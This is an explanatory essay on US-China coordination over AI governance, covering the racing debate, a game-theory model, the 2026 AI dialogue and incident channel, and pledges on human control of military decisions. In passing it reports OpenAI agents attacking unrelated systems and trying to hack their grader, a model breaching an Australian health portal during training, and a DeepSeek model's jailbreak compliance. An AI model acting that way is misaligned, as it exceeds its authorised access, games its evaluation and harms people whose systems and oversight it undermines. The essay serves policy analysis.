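# Whether rival powers can coordinate the governance of AI

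## What it means for rivals to coordinate on AI

AI governance covers the laws, standards, tests and agreements through which governments try to steer how AI is built and used. The United States and China matter most to it because their companies make most of the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Each government treats the other as a strategic competitor, meaning a rival for military, economic and technological power with which it is not at war. Such rivals can coordinate without trust or a treaty. They might compare the tests they run on new models, warn each other of accidents, or agree on a limit and inspect each other's data centres. People disagree about how far to coordinate with a government whose other uses of AI they object to, and about whether those objections hinder coordination.

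According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), American companies chase the most capable models with the best chips and ever more data centres, while Chinese companies aim for wide adoption of cheaper models that anyone can download. President Donald Trump often says that the nation that leads on AI "wins", and he resists regulation, arguing that it would help China. Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead "of utmost importance" in May 2026 and also wanted to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. By November, Bessent had added the aim of preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*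 (2026).

Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, presents the Chinese side in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping urged countries to keep AI "secure and controllable" and always under human control, to set up early-warning and emergency systems, and to prevent abuse. Xiao concedes that Beijing has published no clear agenda for its talks with Washington, which leaves the Americans to shape many of the items.

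### Where values and interests collide

Liberal democracies start from the individual's rights against the state, including speech, privacy and a fair trial. The Chinese government starts from social stability under Communist Party rule and from state sovereignty, by which it means that outsiders have no say in how a country governs its people and its networks. According to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, the result in China is dozens of documents on generative AI, on top of an older internet framework that controls the information environment, partly for political repression and partly to address real social ills. The United States has mostly left AI to markets, lawsuits and existing agencies. In China, the pursuit of stability also includes protecting workers. A court in Hangzhou recently ruled against a company that dismissed a supervisor for refusing a lower-paid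 post after AI took over much of the work.

American and Chinese interests in AI collide over military power, chips and partnerships with third countries. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reports that Chinese military strategists see AI as the way to catch up with US forces and then pass them. The Chinese army already buys commercial models, including some from the company DeepSeek that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Washington limits China's supply of advanced chips through export controls, which forbid sales abroad or require a licence for them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Beijing answers that Washington wants a monopoly. Both countries are also courting partners in Southeast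 Asia, according to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026).

### Shared risks and contested uses

Some dangers would hurt both countries no matter who caused them. One is misuse by non-state groups, such as terrorists who get a model's help with a biological weapon. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, repeat the point that a cyberattack that stopped much of China's manufacturing would hit the rest of the world about as hard as COVID did. Another danger is loss of control. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Xiao notes that a freely available Chinese model helped contain the agents. A third danger is accidental escalation. An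 AI system might raise a false alarm or launch a cyber operation nobody ordered, and the other government, short of time and information, might mistake it for an attack and retaliate.

Surveillance differs from other AI risks because the technology is working as its owners intend. According to Anthropic, Chinese state security agencies in Xinjiang combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress people on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. Beijing presents its measures there as counter-terrorism and public order. An agreement on surveillance would require Beijing to give up a tool it values, whereas governments already have reason to do what an agreement on pathogens would require.

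The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. Xiao's list of promising joint projects includes coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation, and the chair's statement at the conference where Xi spoke called for cooperation against AI abuse by extremist groups. A government that counts peaceful dissent as extremism, or true reports as disinformation, could include censorship under either heading. Cooperation on "misuse" is therefore safer when the parties name specific acts, such as synthesizing a pathogen or attacking a power grid, rather than kinds of speakers.

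### Five positions

Supporters of broad cooperation want the two powers to agree on the pace and limits of advanced AI. A commentary from LawAI, an institute for law and AI, argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. If both powers get transformative AI at about the same time, the present balance of power survives.

Separate tracks means working with a rival on one matter while opposing it on another, without making either depend on the other. Xiao argues for cooperation alongside competition, and MacCarthy and Schonander want technical talks on shared risks without waiting for wider agreement. American policy in late 2026 looks similar in practice. Bessent announced a channel for warning of AI incidents, and said in the same speech that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". Few people argue for complete separation. Xiao, for example, asks both governments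 to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks, which would make the timing of sanctions depend on the talks.

Linkage makes cooperation on one matter depend on concessions in another. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from the premise that China will never sign a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They argue that Washington should therefore be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and use the threat to get a deal that binds both countries. A government could also use linkage to press for human rights, by refusing AI safety talks until China stops its surveillance in Xinjiang.

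Others would begin with a bloc of like-minded states. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* attributes this view to an earlier Amodei essay, in which democracies use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies. Amodei's September essay likewise puts coordination among companies in democratic countries ahead of coordination with authoritarian governments, which it calls for only "to the extent this is possible".

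Anthropic's *2028* gives priority to keeping the American lead, as does Bessent when he speaks about the lead. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* takes a milder position. It recommends extending the lead to gain time and bargaining power, while developing ways to verify compliance with agreements and keeping diplomacy open.

One person can hold several of these views at once. Amodei says that slowing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". In the same essay, he asks Washington to refuse China chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Beijing ignored the offer of cooperation and responded to the pressure, with its foreign ministry speaking of "fearmongering" and the state-run Global Times of a "Cold War playbook". Yet later that month Xi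 agreed with Trump on the incident channel, so a public rebuke is weak evidence that pressure rules out a narrow deal.

### The argument over racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that national self-interest, the reason given for racing, does not justify it. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They find four assumptions behind the wish to build AGI first: that it is feasible soon, that it gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage (enough superiority to dominate everyone else), that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or soon will be.

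They grant all four but argue that racing is still a bad bet. The possible catastrophes include a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with human values, a small group's misuse of AI that obeys it, and a preventive war started by the side about to lose. Making AI obedient prevents only the first. Laws and institutions adapt slowly, and a race gives them no time to do so. Safety research suffers too, since a test that finds a model dangerous is of little use to a developer that cannot stop without losing the race. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the models at each level of capability.

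Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question the assumptions. A rival slightly behind may still be able to defend itself, so dominance might require a very large lead, and the rival can shrink that lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre. It is also uncertain whether the other side will race. A state that races because it expects its rival to do so gives that rival a reason to race, making the prediction self-fulfilling. They decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its rival would race no matter what, because they think no state is ever in that position.

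The best reply is that keeping a lead is different from racing. Anthropic expects a long contest for advantage, with no finish line. On this view, the danger is a close contest, in which companies rush out models and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. An American lead of 12 to 24 months would leave room for care and give Americans more influence over Chinese safety practice. Judging by Anthropic's figures, that practice needs improvement. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety results as of 2025, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for American reference models. Amodei adds that developers could slow down together without the United States losing its lead.

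This answers much of the objection about haste, but less of the objection about provoking the other side. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one nation's defensive steps look like aggression to another, and both arm. The reply also depends on a lasting lead, and Anthropic itself says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close through loopholes in the chip rules and by distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in closing off both. On the other side of the debate, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that no race was under way in 2025 is harder to defend after a year of presidents and companies talking as if one were.

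It matters a great deal whether a rival negotiates more readily when it is close behind or far behind. LawAI's commentary says close behind, Anthropic says far behind, and Bessent claims that the American lead brought Beijing to the table. The Chinese reaction to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that the company withheld it from the public, is consistent with both views. One ChinaFile contributor saw both worry about China's defences and new urgency for China to build its own offensive tools.

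### Interoperability, norms and verification

Interoperability is the ability of different countries' rules, standards and tests to work together without being identical. Boeing and Airbus compete for the same customers under common safety standards, and supporters see no reason why AI companies couldn't do the same. Xiao proposes shared methods for evaluating models, along with compatible watermarks and provenance tools, which mark content as AI-made and record where it came from. This approach is attractive because neither side has to change its political system. However, a good test for dangerous knowledge can reveal that knowledge, and a tool that traces a fake video to its source may also trace a real video to the dissident who made it. Compatible tests also don't require anyone to act on a bad result.

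A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave. It need not be legally binding or backed by inspections. Bessent described a norm in the making when he said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xiao suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber operations. States can agree on norms quickly and without exposing secrets, and a government can point to a specific breach when the other side breaks one. Critics cited by one ChinaFile contributor say that Beijing has a long history of dissembling in military talks and arms control, and would use engagement as cover for complaints about export controls. A norm offers little protection against a party that signs in bad faith and expects to go undetected.

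Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander point to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data. Verification lets states make a deal without trusting each other. But it may also expose trade and military secrets, and it gets harder if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think frontier models may continue to need large, visible computing sites, which are the easiest thing to inspect. They also distinguish verification, which provides information about compliance, from enforcement, which penalizes violations.

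### A small game

A simple model shows how verification and fear of the race itself can change a government's choice. Two powers, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their AI development or race. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1, although both could have had 3 by restraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

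Inspection can give both sides reason to keep an agreement on restraint. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, and a caught cheat gets 1 because the other side imposes penalties or resumes its own programme, then cheating on a partner who keeps the agreement is worth 4(1 − q) + 1q, or 4 − 3q. Restraint is worth 3, so cheating brings no gain if q is at least one third. The agreement can therefore hold even if inspectors miss up to two thirds of cheating. The required detection rate also depends on the penalty. If a caught cheat still got 2, q would have to be at least one half.

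Rivals still need some trust even with inspection. Let p be A's estimate of the chance that B restrains, let q be the chance that inspection catches a cheat, and suppose a restrainer whose partner cheats still gets 0. A then does better to restrain only if p is at least 1/(3q). If q is one third, A must be certain that B will restrain, but if q is two thirds, a 50% chance is enough.

If there are no inspectors but racing alone is itself dangerous, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, the lone racer gets 2 instead of 4. Restraint is then worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p, so restraint is best once p is at least one half. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side wants to restrain if the other will, but both may still race out of fear. Talks that only change beliefs can be enough in this case. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University made a similar practical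 point to ABC News, saying that Trump and Xi need only "create political space by acknowledging AI poses risks to both countries". If a lone racer does better than it would under mutual restraint, such talks change nothing, and the parties need inspectors and penalties.

Nobody has measured these payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use similar tables and warn against reading anything into the numbers beyond their order, so the thresholds of one third and one half are only illustrations. The model also treats the two sides as equal, but in a real contest the side that is behind may think mutual restraint would keep it behind permanently. The model leaves out companies with their own plans, inspectors who accuse an honest party, and partial restraint.

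The payoffs also leave out surveillance. If China's surveillance would continue at the same level whether or not the powers race, it lowers every American payoff by the same amount and doesn't affect the choice between racing and restraint. This is the argument for handling surveillance and AI coordination on separate tracks. The argument fails if the agreement itself would support surveillance, by supplying tools or respectability, or if the level of surveillance depends on who is ahead in AI. Anthropic believes the level does depend on who is ahead, because frontier models will make surveillance systems cheaper and more pervasive for whichever government has them.

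## The talks between the United States and China and their channel for AI incidents

Washington and Beijing already practise a loose form of separate tracks on AI. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and did not meet on it again for more than two years. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open an incident channel for warning each other of serious events involving AI systems. By mid-November, neither had said publicly what counts as an incident.

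### Geneva and the two years after it

The United States and China sent different kinds of officials to the talks in Geneva. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led Beijing's delegation, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. China's science ministry, industry ministry, economic planners and internet regulator played supporting roles. Geopolitechs concludes that Washington wanted a specialised forum for managing risk, while Beijing hoped to stabilise the whole relationship, much as it had hoped to do through earlier climate talks.

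At the meeting, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Geopolitechs interprets this as a reference to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese objected strongly to American pressure on their AI sector, including export controls on chips. The meeting produced no joint statement, joint project or new rules.

The United States and China did not hold a second meeting. The evidence only partly supports the explanation that the delegations were mismatched, with American experts wanting to discuss dangerous models and Chinese diplomats wanting relief from export controls. Chinese technical agencies also attended, and the Americans raised Chinese surveillance, which is about as far from the safety of frontier models as chip sales are. Despite these grievances, both governments found the meeting useful and signalled that they wanted to continue. In their published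 summaries, Washington called the talks "candid and constructive", and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

The gap probably owes more to American politics than to the choice of delegates. President Joe Biden last met Xi in Lima in November 2024, and they affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump took office two months later. Many people expected the new administration to restart the AI talks, according to Geopolitechs, but it showed little enthusiasm, and the two governments negotiated mostly about chips and computing power.

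### The restart in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced anything by then, so the American account comes from two interviews that don't quite match. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but found it "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He had just described the jump in ability that came with Mythos, and he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months.

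Bessent's aim was the easier one to share, since a guardrail on the companies themselves might cost one country more than the other.

Negotiators discussed the subject in New York in September, during the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry described the session as the first AI dialogue under that trade mechanism. Bessent called the talks a success, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). The Chinese side called the economic exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). These descriptions are poor evidence of progress, because both governments used nearly the same words after Geneva.

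The change of negotiators matters more. Security officials and diplomats ran the Geneva meeting, but in 2026 the US Treasury and China's economic team took over. These teams meet often, so they discuss AI regularly without needing a new forum. AI is also now negotiated alongside tariffs and rare earths, where each side expects something in return for any concession.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The next day, both governments published statements that included the dialogue and the channel. Madhani, Tang and colleagues (2026) of the Associated Press judged in *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* that the leaders had put personal rapport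 ahead of substantial agreements.

### Two accounts of one agreement

The White House published its version in a fact sheet, and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the main passages. The Chinese foreign ministry issued a one-page readout, which the Associated Press described as light on details in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, published a short report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Bessent added to the American agenda in a speech on 10 November. The table compares the American and Chinese versions.

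| Matter | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Name of the technology | Both leaders chose "super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI-related incidents |
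| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Testing of models before release | An expected topic | Not listed |
| Human authority over the technology | An expected topic | Not listed |
| Military crisis communications | Faster work on them | Faster work, and a memorandum for the two militaries to sign |

Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xinhua, however, wrote only of "AI". Guo did the same two days later, when he said that China would keep up its exchanges through "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", as Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports. Xi may have agreed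 only to let the Americans use the term.

The name may affect which incidents get reported through the channel. An American official who took "super intelligence" literally could decide that a malfunction in a moderately capable model needs no notice, while a Chinese official would expect to hear of any serious event that involves AI. The two governments could avoid this problem by listing the kinds of events that require notice, whatever they call the technology.

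The Straits Times reported that Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* points out that China's public summary mentioned neither testing nor his other topic, human judgment. Their absence from a one-page summary doesn't mean China refused to discuss them. Other differences between the two sides' accounts concern only trade. ABC News attributes China's promise to buy American coal, and the passage on restoring rare-earth shipments, to the White House.

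In October, Yuyuan Tantian, an account owned by China's state broadcaster, published a fuller Chinese agenda in a commentary titled *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations had told the account that there was very little time in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. Yuyuan Tantian suggests that they first define a "major" risk and decide which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what the consequences are if it doesn't report. Washington has announced nothing as strict as consequences for failing to report. Finally, Yuyuan Tantian suggests placing AI governance in a wider framework that gives more countries a voice. Guo similarly called the United Nations the main channel for global AI governance,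 but Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, insisted that the dialogue must not move towards any such arrangement.

### The November round and the meeting in Miami

It remains unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, would advance the dialogue. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not announced a separate date for the dialogue. Trump and Xi met two days later. AsiaOne's account of Bessent's remarks on his return mentions military AI, chips and trade, but no session of the AI dialogue. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion column by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November. The officials may have met quietly or let the date slip, or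 the two governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the promised exchange.

Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit at Trump's Doral golf club in Miami. In July, Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, reported from unnamed sources that Washington was hollowing out the G20's own agenda and treating the summit as a setting for this meeting. AsiaOne expects the two presidents to discuss trade. They have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country and decide what happens to their tariff truce, which they extended by two months in September. They could also publish a definition of an AI incident, a modest agreement that would make the channel much more useful.

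### A design for the missing parts

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, offer a plan for much of what the governments left open. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, they propose a standing body with four functions:

1. It would develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, and a common way of classifying them.
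2. Its members would routinely exchange information about risks, incidents and their own countries' rules.
3. It would set up procedures for notifying the other side of an incident.
4. After an incident, the two sides would consult and review what had happened.

The functions depend on one another. An official needs a definition of an incident to decide whether to send a notice, and the reviews would show where that definition had been too wide or too narrow.

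Each government would appoint a representative to lead a coordinating group, as the two did for the Strategic and Economic Dialogue, the yearly high-level talks they held from 2009 to 2016. Its subgroups would cover both military and civilian matters and include technical officials, people from the AI companies and cybersecurity specialists. Godek and Elmgren would leave military AI in the physical world, such as autonomous ships and aircraft, to existing defence channels, including the telephone link between the two defence ministries. They would introduce the whole structure in phases.

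Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They conclude from this and similar precedents that the two countries can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in it. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022, along with the two countries' defence policy talks, in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the militaries didn't resume them until 2024. China could leave an AI body in the same way, probably during the kind of crisis in which a warning would matter most. This is a good reason to keep the alert line separate from the meetings, so that someone still answers it if the meetings stop.

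Godek and Elmgren leave it to the dialogue itself to set the notification procedures. Under any procedures, a notice has to pass through several people. A company that discovers its agent has entered a network it shouldn't have tells its own government, where an official decides whether the event is serious enough to report. A duty officer then contacts a counterpart abroad, who has to reach the people defending the affected network. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on covers only the link between the two duty officers. On the American side, the link between company and government may be weaker. Bessent said in May of the government's safety work with the leading companies that "Everything has been voluntary by the companies".

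### Testing the channel on the Australian incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal for data on the country's public health insurance. The model was in an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes, and OpenAI reported no evidence that it had accessed individual records. The Australian government learned of the intrusion only in September, Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

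The channel between the United States and China did not exist in June, and Australia is not part of it. The incident is still a useful test case for it because it was real, ambiguous, and embarrassing enough that a company or government might prefer to keep it quiet.

Whether the intrusion would have triggered a notice to Beijing depends almost entirely on how the threshold is worded. In the talks before the September summit, as Stan reports, Washington proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. An intrusion into a foreign statistics portal, with no sign of stolen records, probably doesn't qualify. A threshold based on serious harm would probably exclude it too. Yuyuan Tantian writes of models that escape or run out of control, which probably does cover an agent that left a training exercise and entered a government's computers. Bessent's description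 falls between these. He spoke of a serious incident involving the notifying country's own models, wherever the damage occurs, so the result depends on who decides what is serious.

If the same agent had entered a Chinese health ministry portal, the defenders would have seen an intruder working at machine speed from American servers. They could not have known that it came from a training exercise or that it would leave the patient records alone. The harm would have been as small as in Australia, but the danger would have been much greater because of what Beijing might have believed about the intrusion.

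A threshold based on harm therefore misses the cases the channel exists for. A better rule would depend on whether an AI system has entered or attacked someone else's computers without permission, and whether the government on the receiving end could reasonably mistake this for a hostile act. Under that rule, the June incident called for an urgent notice to Canberra but not to Beijing. The Chinese could have heard about it later through the routine exchange of information that Godek and Elmgren propose. The reason to tell them at all, according to Yuyuan Tantian, is that without notices there is no record of cases from which to learn how such risks develop.

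The rule is harder to apply to that summer's swarm of OpenAI agents, which attacked systems unrelated to its task. If any of those systems might have been in China, the rule would have required a warning before anyone had confirmed whether they were. OpenAI's engineers would then have had to tell a rival government about a failure they did not yet understand, which few companies will do willingly.

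To stop a government from retaliating by mistake, a notice has to arrive before that government decides what to do, which probably means within hours of the discovery rather than three months later. In a very short first message, the United States could identify the intruder as an American AI system, say that nobody had ordered the intrusion, list the network addresses the agent had used, and state whether the agent had stopped. It could explain the cause days later. The message should go to a desk that is staffed day and night and has a direct line to the country's cyber defenders. A finance ministry seems ill suited to host such a desk, even if it negotiated the channel.

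### Objections to the talks and the channel

Some of the details that make a technical exchange useful also make it dangerous. A full account of how an agent broke into a network shows others how to do the same and reveals to a rival what the model can do. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hinder progress. A short first notice like the one above would meet this condition. The later review carries more risk because it has to identify the cause to be useful. The parties could delay the review until the victim had fixed the vulnerability, and the developer could describe the failure without handing over the model. Even so, a useful review will sometimes require information that American officials want to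 keep secret, and they will usually withhold it.

As of mid-November, the public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. The subgroups that Godek and Elmgren propose would need people who understand both frontier models and network defence, and the companies compete for the same people. Their phased approach would partly address this staffing problem, because the governments could start with two duty desks and a list of contacts, which cost little. They could leave the larger structure until they had real notices to learn from.

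According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one side will mistake a technical event for an attack. LaRoche cites the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. In LaRoche's view, the United States and China still have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a notice and no common understanding of how to respond. A notice could also mislead, because a government might report a deliberate attack as an accident.

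A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a notice can help. Suppose Chinese analysts find an American AI agent in a government network and think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose also that Washington promptly reports 90% of its accidents and falsely reports 30% of its attacks as accidents. Out of 100 such intrusions, Washington would report 60 as accidents, of which 45 would be accidents and 15 would be attacks. A notice would therefore lower the probability of an attack from 50% to 15/60, or 25%.

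If no notice comes, the probability of an attack rises to 87.5% (35/40), because 35 of the same 100 intrusions would be attacks without a notice and only 5 would be accidents without one. Once a channel exists, a missing notice is therefore evidence of an attack, and a company that spends two days consulting its lawyers could make a harmless accident look like one. If Washington sent false notices for its attacks at the same rate as it sent true notices for accidents, a notice would not change the analysts' estimate. A notice should therefore include details they can check, such as the agent's network addresses or the exact time at which it will stop.

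The last objection is that dialogue may replace action, since two presidents can announce a channel, take the credit and let their companies carry on as before. The September summit gives this view some support. Trump agreed to the alert system there, but he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Caixin, Abiri argues that the talks should next address what developers must do before they release a system. This would give the talks something to decide, but Trump resists this kind of guardrail.

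Defenders of the talks answer that institutions have to be in place before a crisis. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing should make regular contact a habit before the first AI crisis. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make the stability between the two leaders "more durable and institutionalized". The objection also depends on the assumption that governments would do more about AI if they talked less. The two years after Geneva offer little evidence for this, since Washington and Beijing had no AI dialogue to use as an excuse for inaction and still spent the time on chips.

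Sceptics of engagement in Washington have different fears. Kratsios accepts diplomacy on AI but rejects what he calls "a globalist scheme of control". Critics who accuse Beijing of a long record of dissembling in arms control worry more that China will take information and give none back. A narrow incident channel partly addresses both concerns. It creates no international authority, and each government can compare the notices it receives with the intrusions its own defenders find. If China's models cause trouble in American networks and no notices arrive, Washington will know that the channel is of little use.

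Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal cooperation might be slow, and that California could go first and build trust and institutions for others to adopt. A state can't speak for American cyber defence, so a California channel would suit exchanges about rules better than urgent warnings. Yuyuan Tantian, as a Chinese state outlet, also has its own reasons to publicise an American politician who is willing to bypass the federal government.

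### Chips for safety

"Chips for safety" means a bargain in which China cooperates on AI safety and the United States relaxes its export controls in return. American sceptics have some reason to expect China to request this. China complained about chip controls in Geneva, and in 2026 the AI dialogue began inside a trade negotiation, where exchanging concessions is normal. But China still wanted the talks to continue after its complaint in Geneva, so it was not treating relaxed controls as a condition for talking.

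On Monday 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. This was close to the opposite of Xiao's advice to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks. On the same day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries would harm the coming summit. According to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026), the spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw lines by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles.

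Xi met Trump anyway, and Bessent said afterwards that competition for supremacy in AI would not affect the two presidents' agreement on military decisions. In the same interview, he defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

This counts slightly in favour of separate tracks. Xi was hosting the summit in Shenzhen and had a strong reason not to snub the American president there over rented chips, and the tariff truce gave both men another reason to meet. It would be stronger evidence if the officials who have to build the incident channel kept working after 16 November, but it's too early to say that they did, because the fate of the November round is unclear.

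How each government divides the work may matter as much as any principle. In Washington, the Treasury leads the dialogue and the Commerce Department writes the chip rules. Bessent had openly described differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chips before playing them down in November. In Beijing, the commerce ministry speaks for a consultation mechanism that covers both trade and AI. A Chinese negotiator can therefore raise chips under another agenda item, and Bessent can't easily refuse to discuss them because the meeting also covers trade.

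It is also unclear how much cooperation Washington could get in exchange for chips. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which AsiaOne calls second-tier. Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few of them while China builds up its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. If Beijing cares more about that industry than about buying from Nvidia, neither offering H200s nor threatening to withhold them will get much cooperation on safety. Rented computing could give Washington more leverage. If Chinese chips really are years behind, access to better ones abroad is valuable, and Beijing might want to bargain over the new restrictions.

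It makes little sense for the United States to give China chips in exchange for an incident channel. Each country already benefits from the other's warnings, and a government that sent them to get chips could stop when the chips stopped coming. But a limit on how capable AI models may become would require a real sacrifice from China, and Beijing might well ask for chips in return.

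## The pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear and military decisions

American and Chinese leaders have made two promises about military AI, separately from the 2026 dialogue. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen two years later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi extended the principle to military action in general. Neither promise provides for inspection, and the governments have not published a joint text of the second.

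### Lima, November 2024

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents agreed on the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point about nuclear weapons.

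Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the pledge to reporters in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). It was the first time the two countries had made this statement, and Sullivan called it a good place to start. He saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to an AI system, but he worried about the long-term danger of two nuclear powers with strong AI industries failing to agree on "basically anything" in either field. When asked, he said the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance that it would carry out the agreement.

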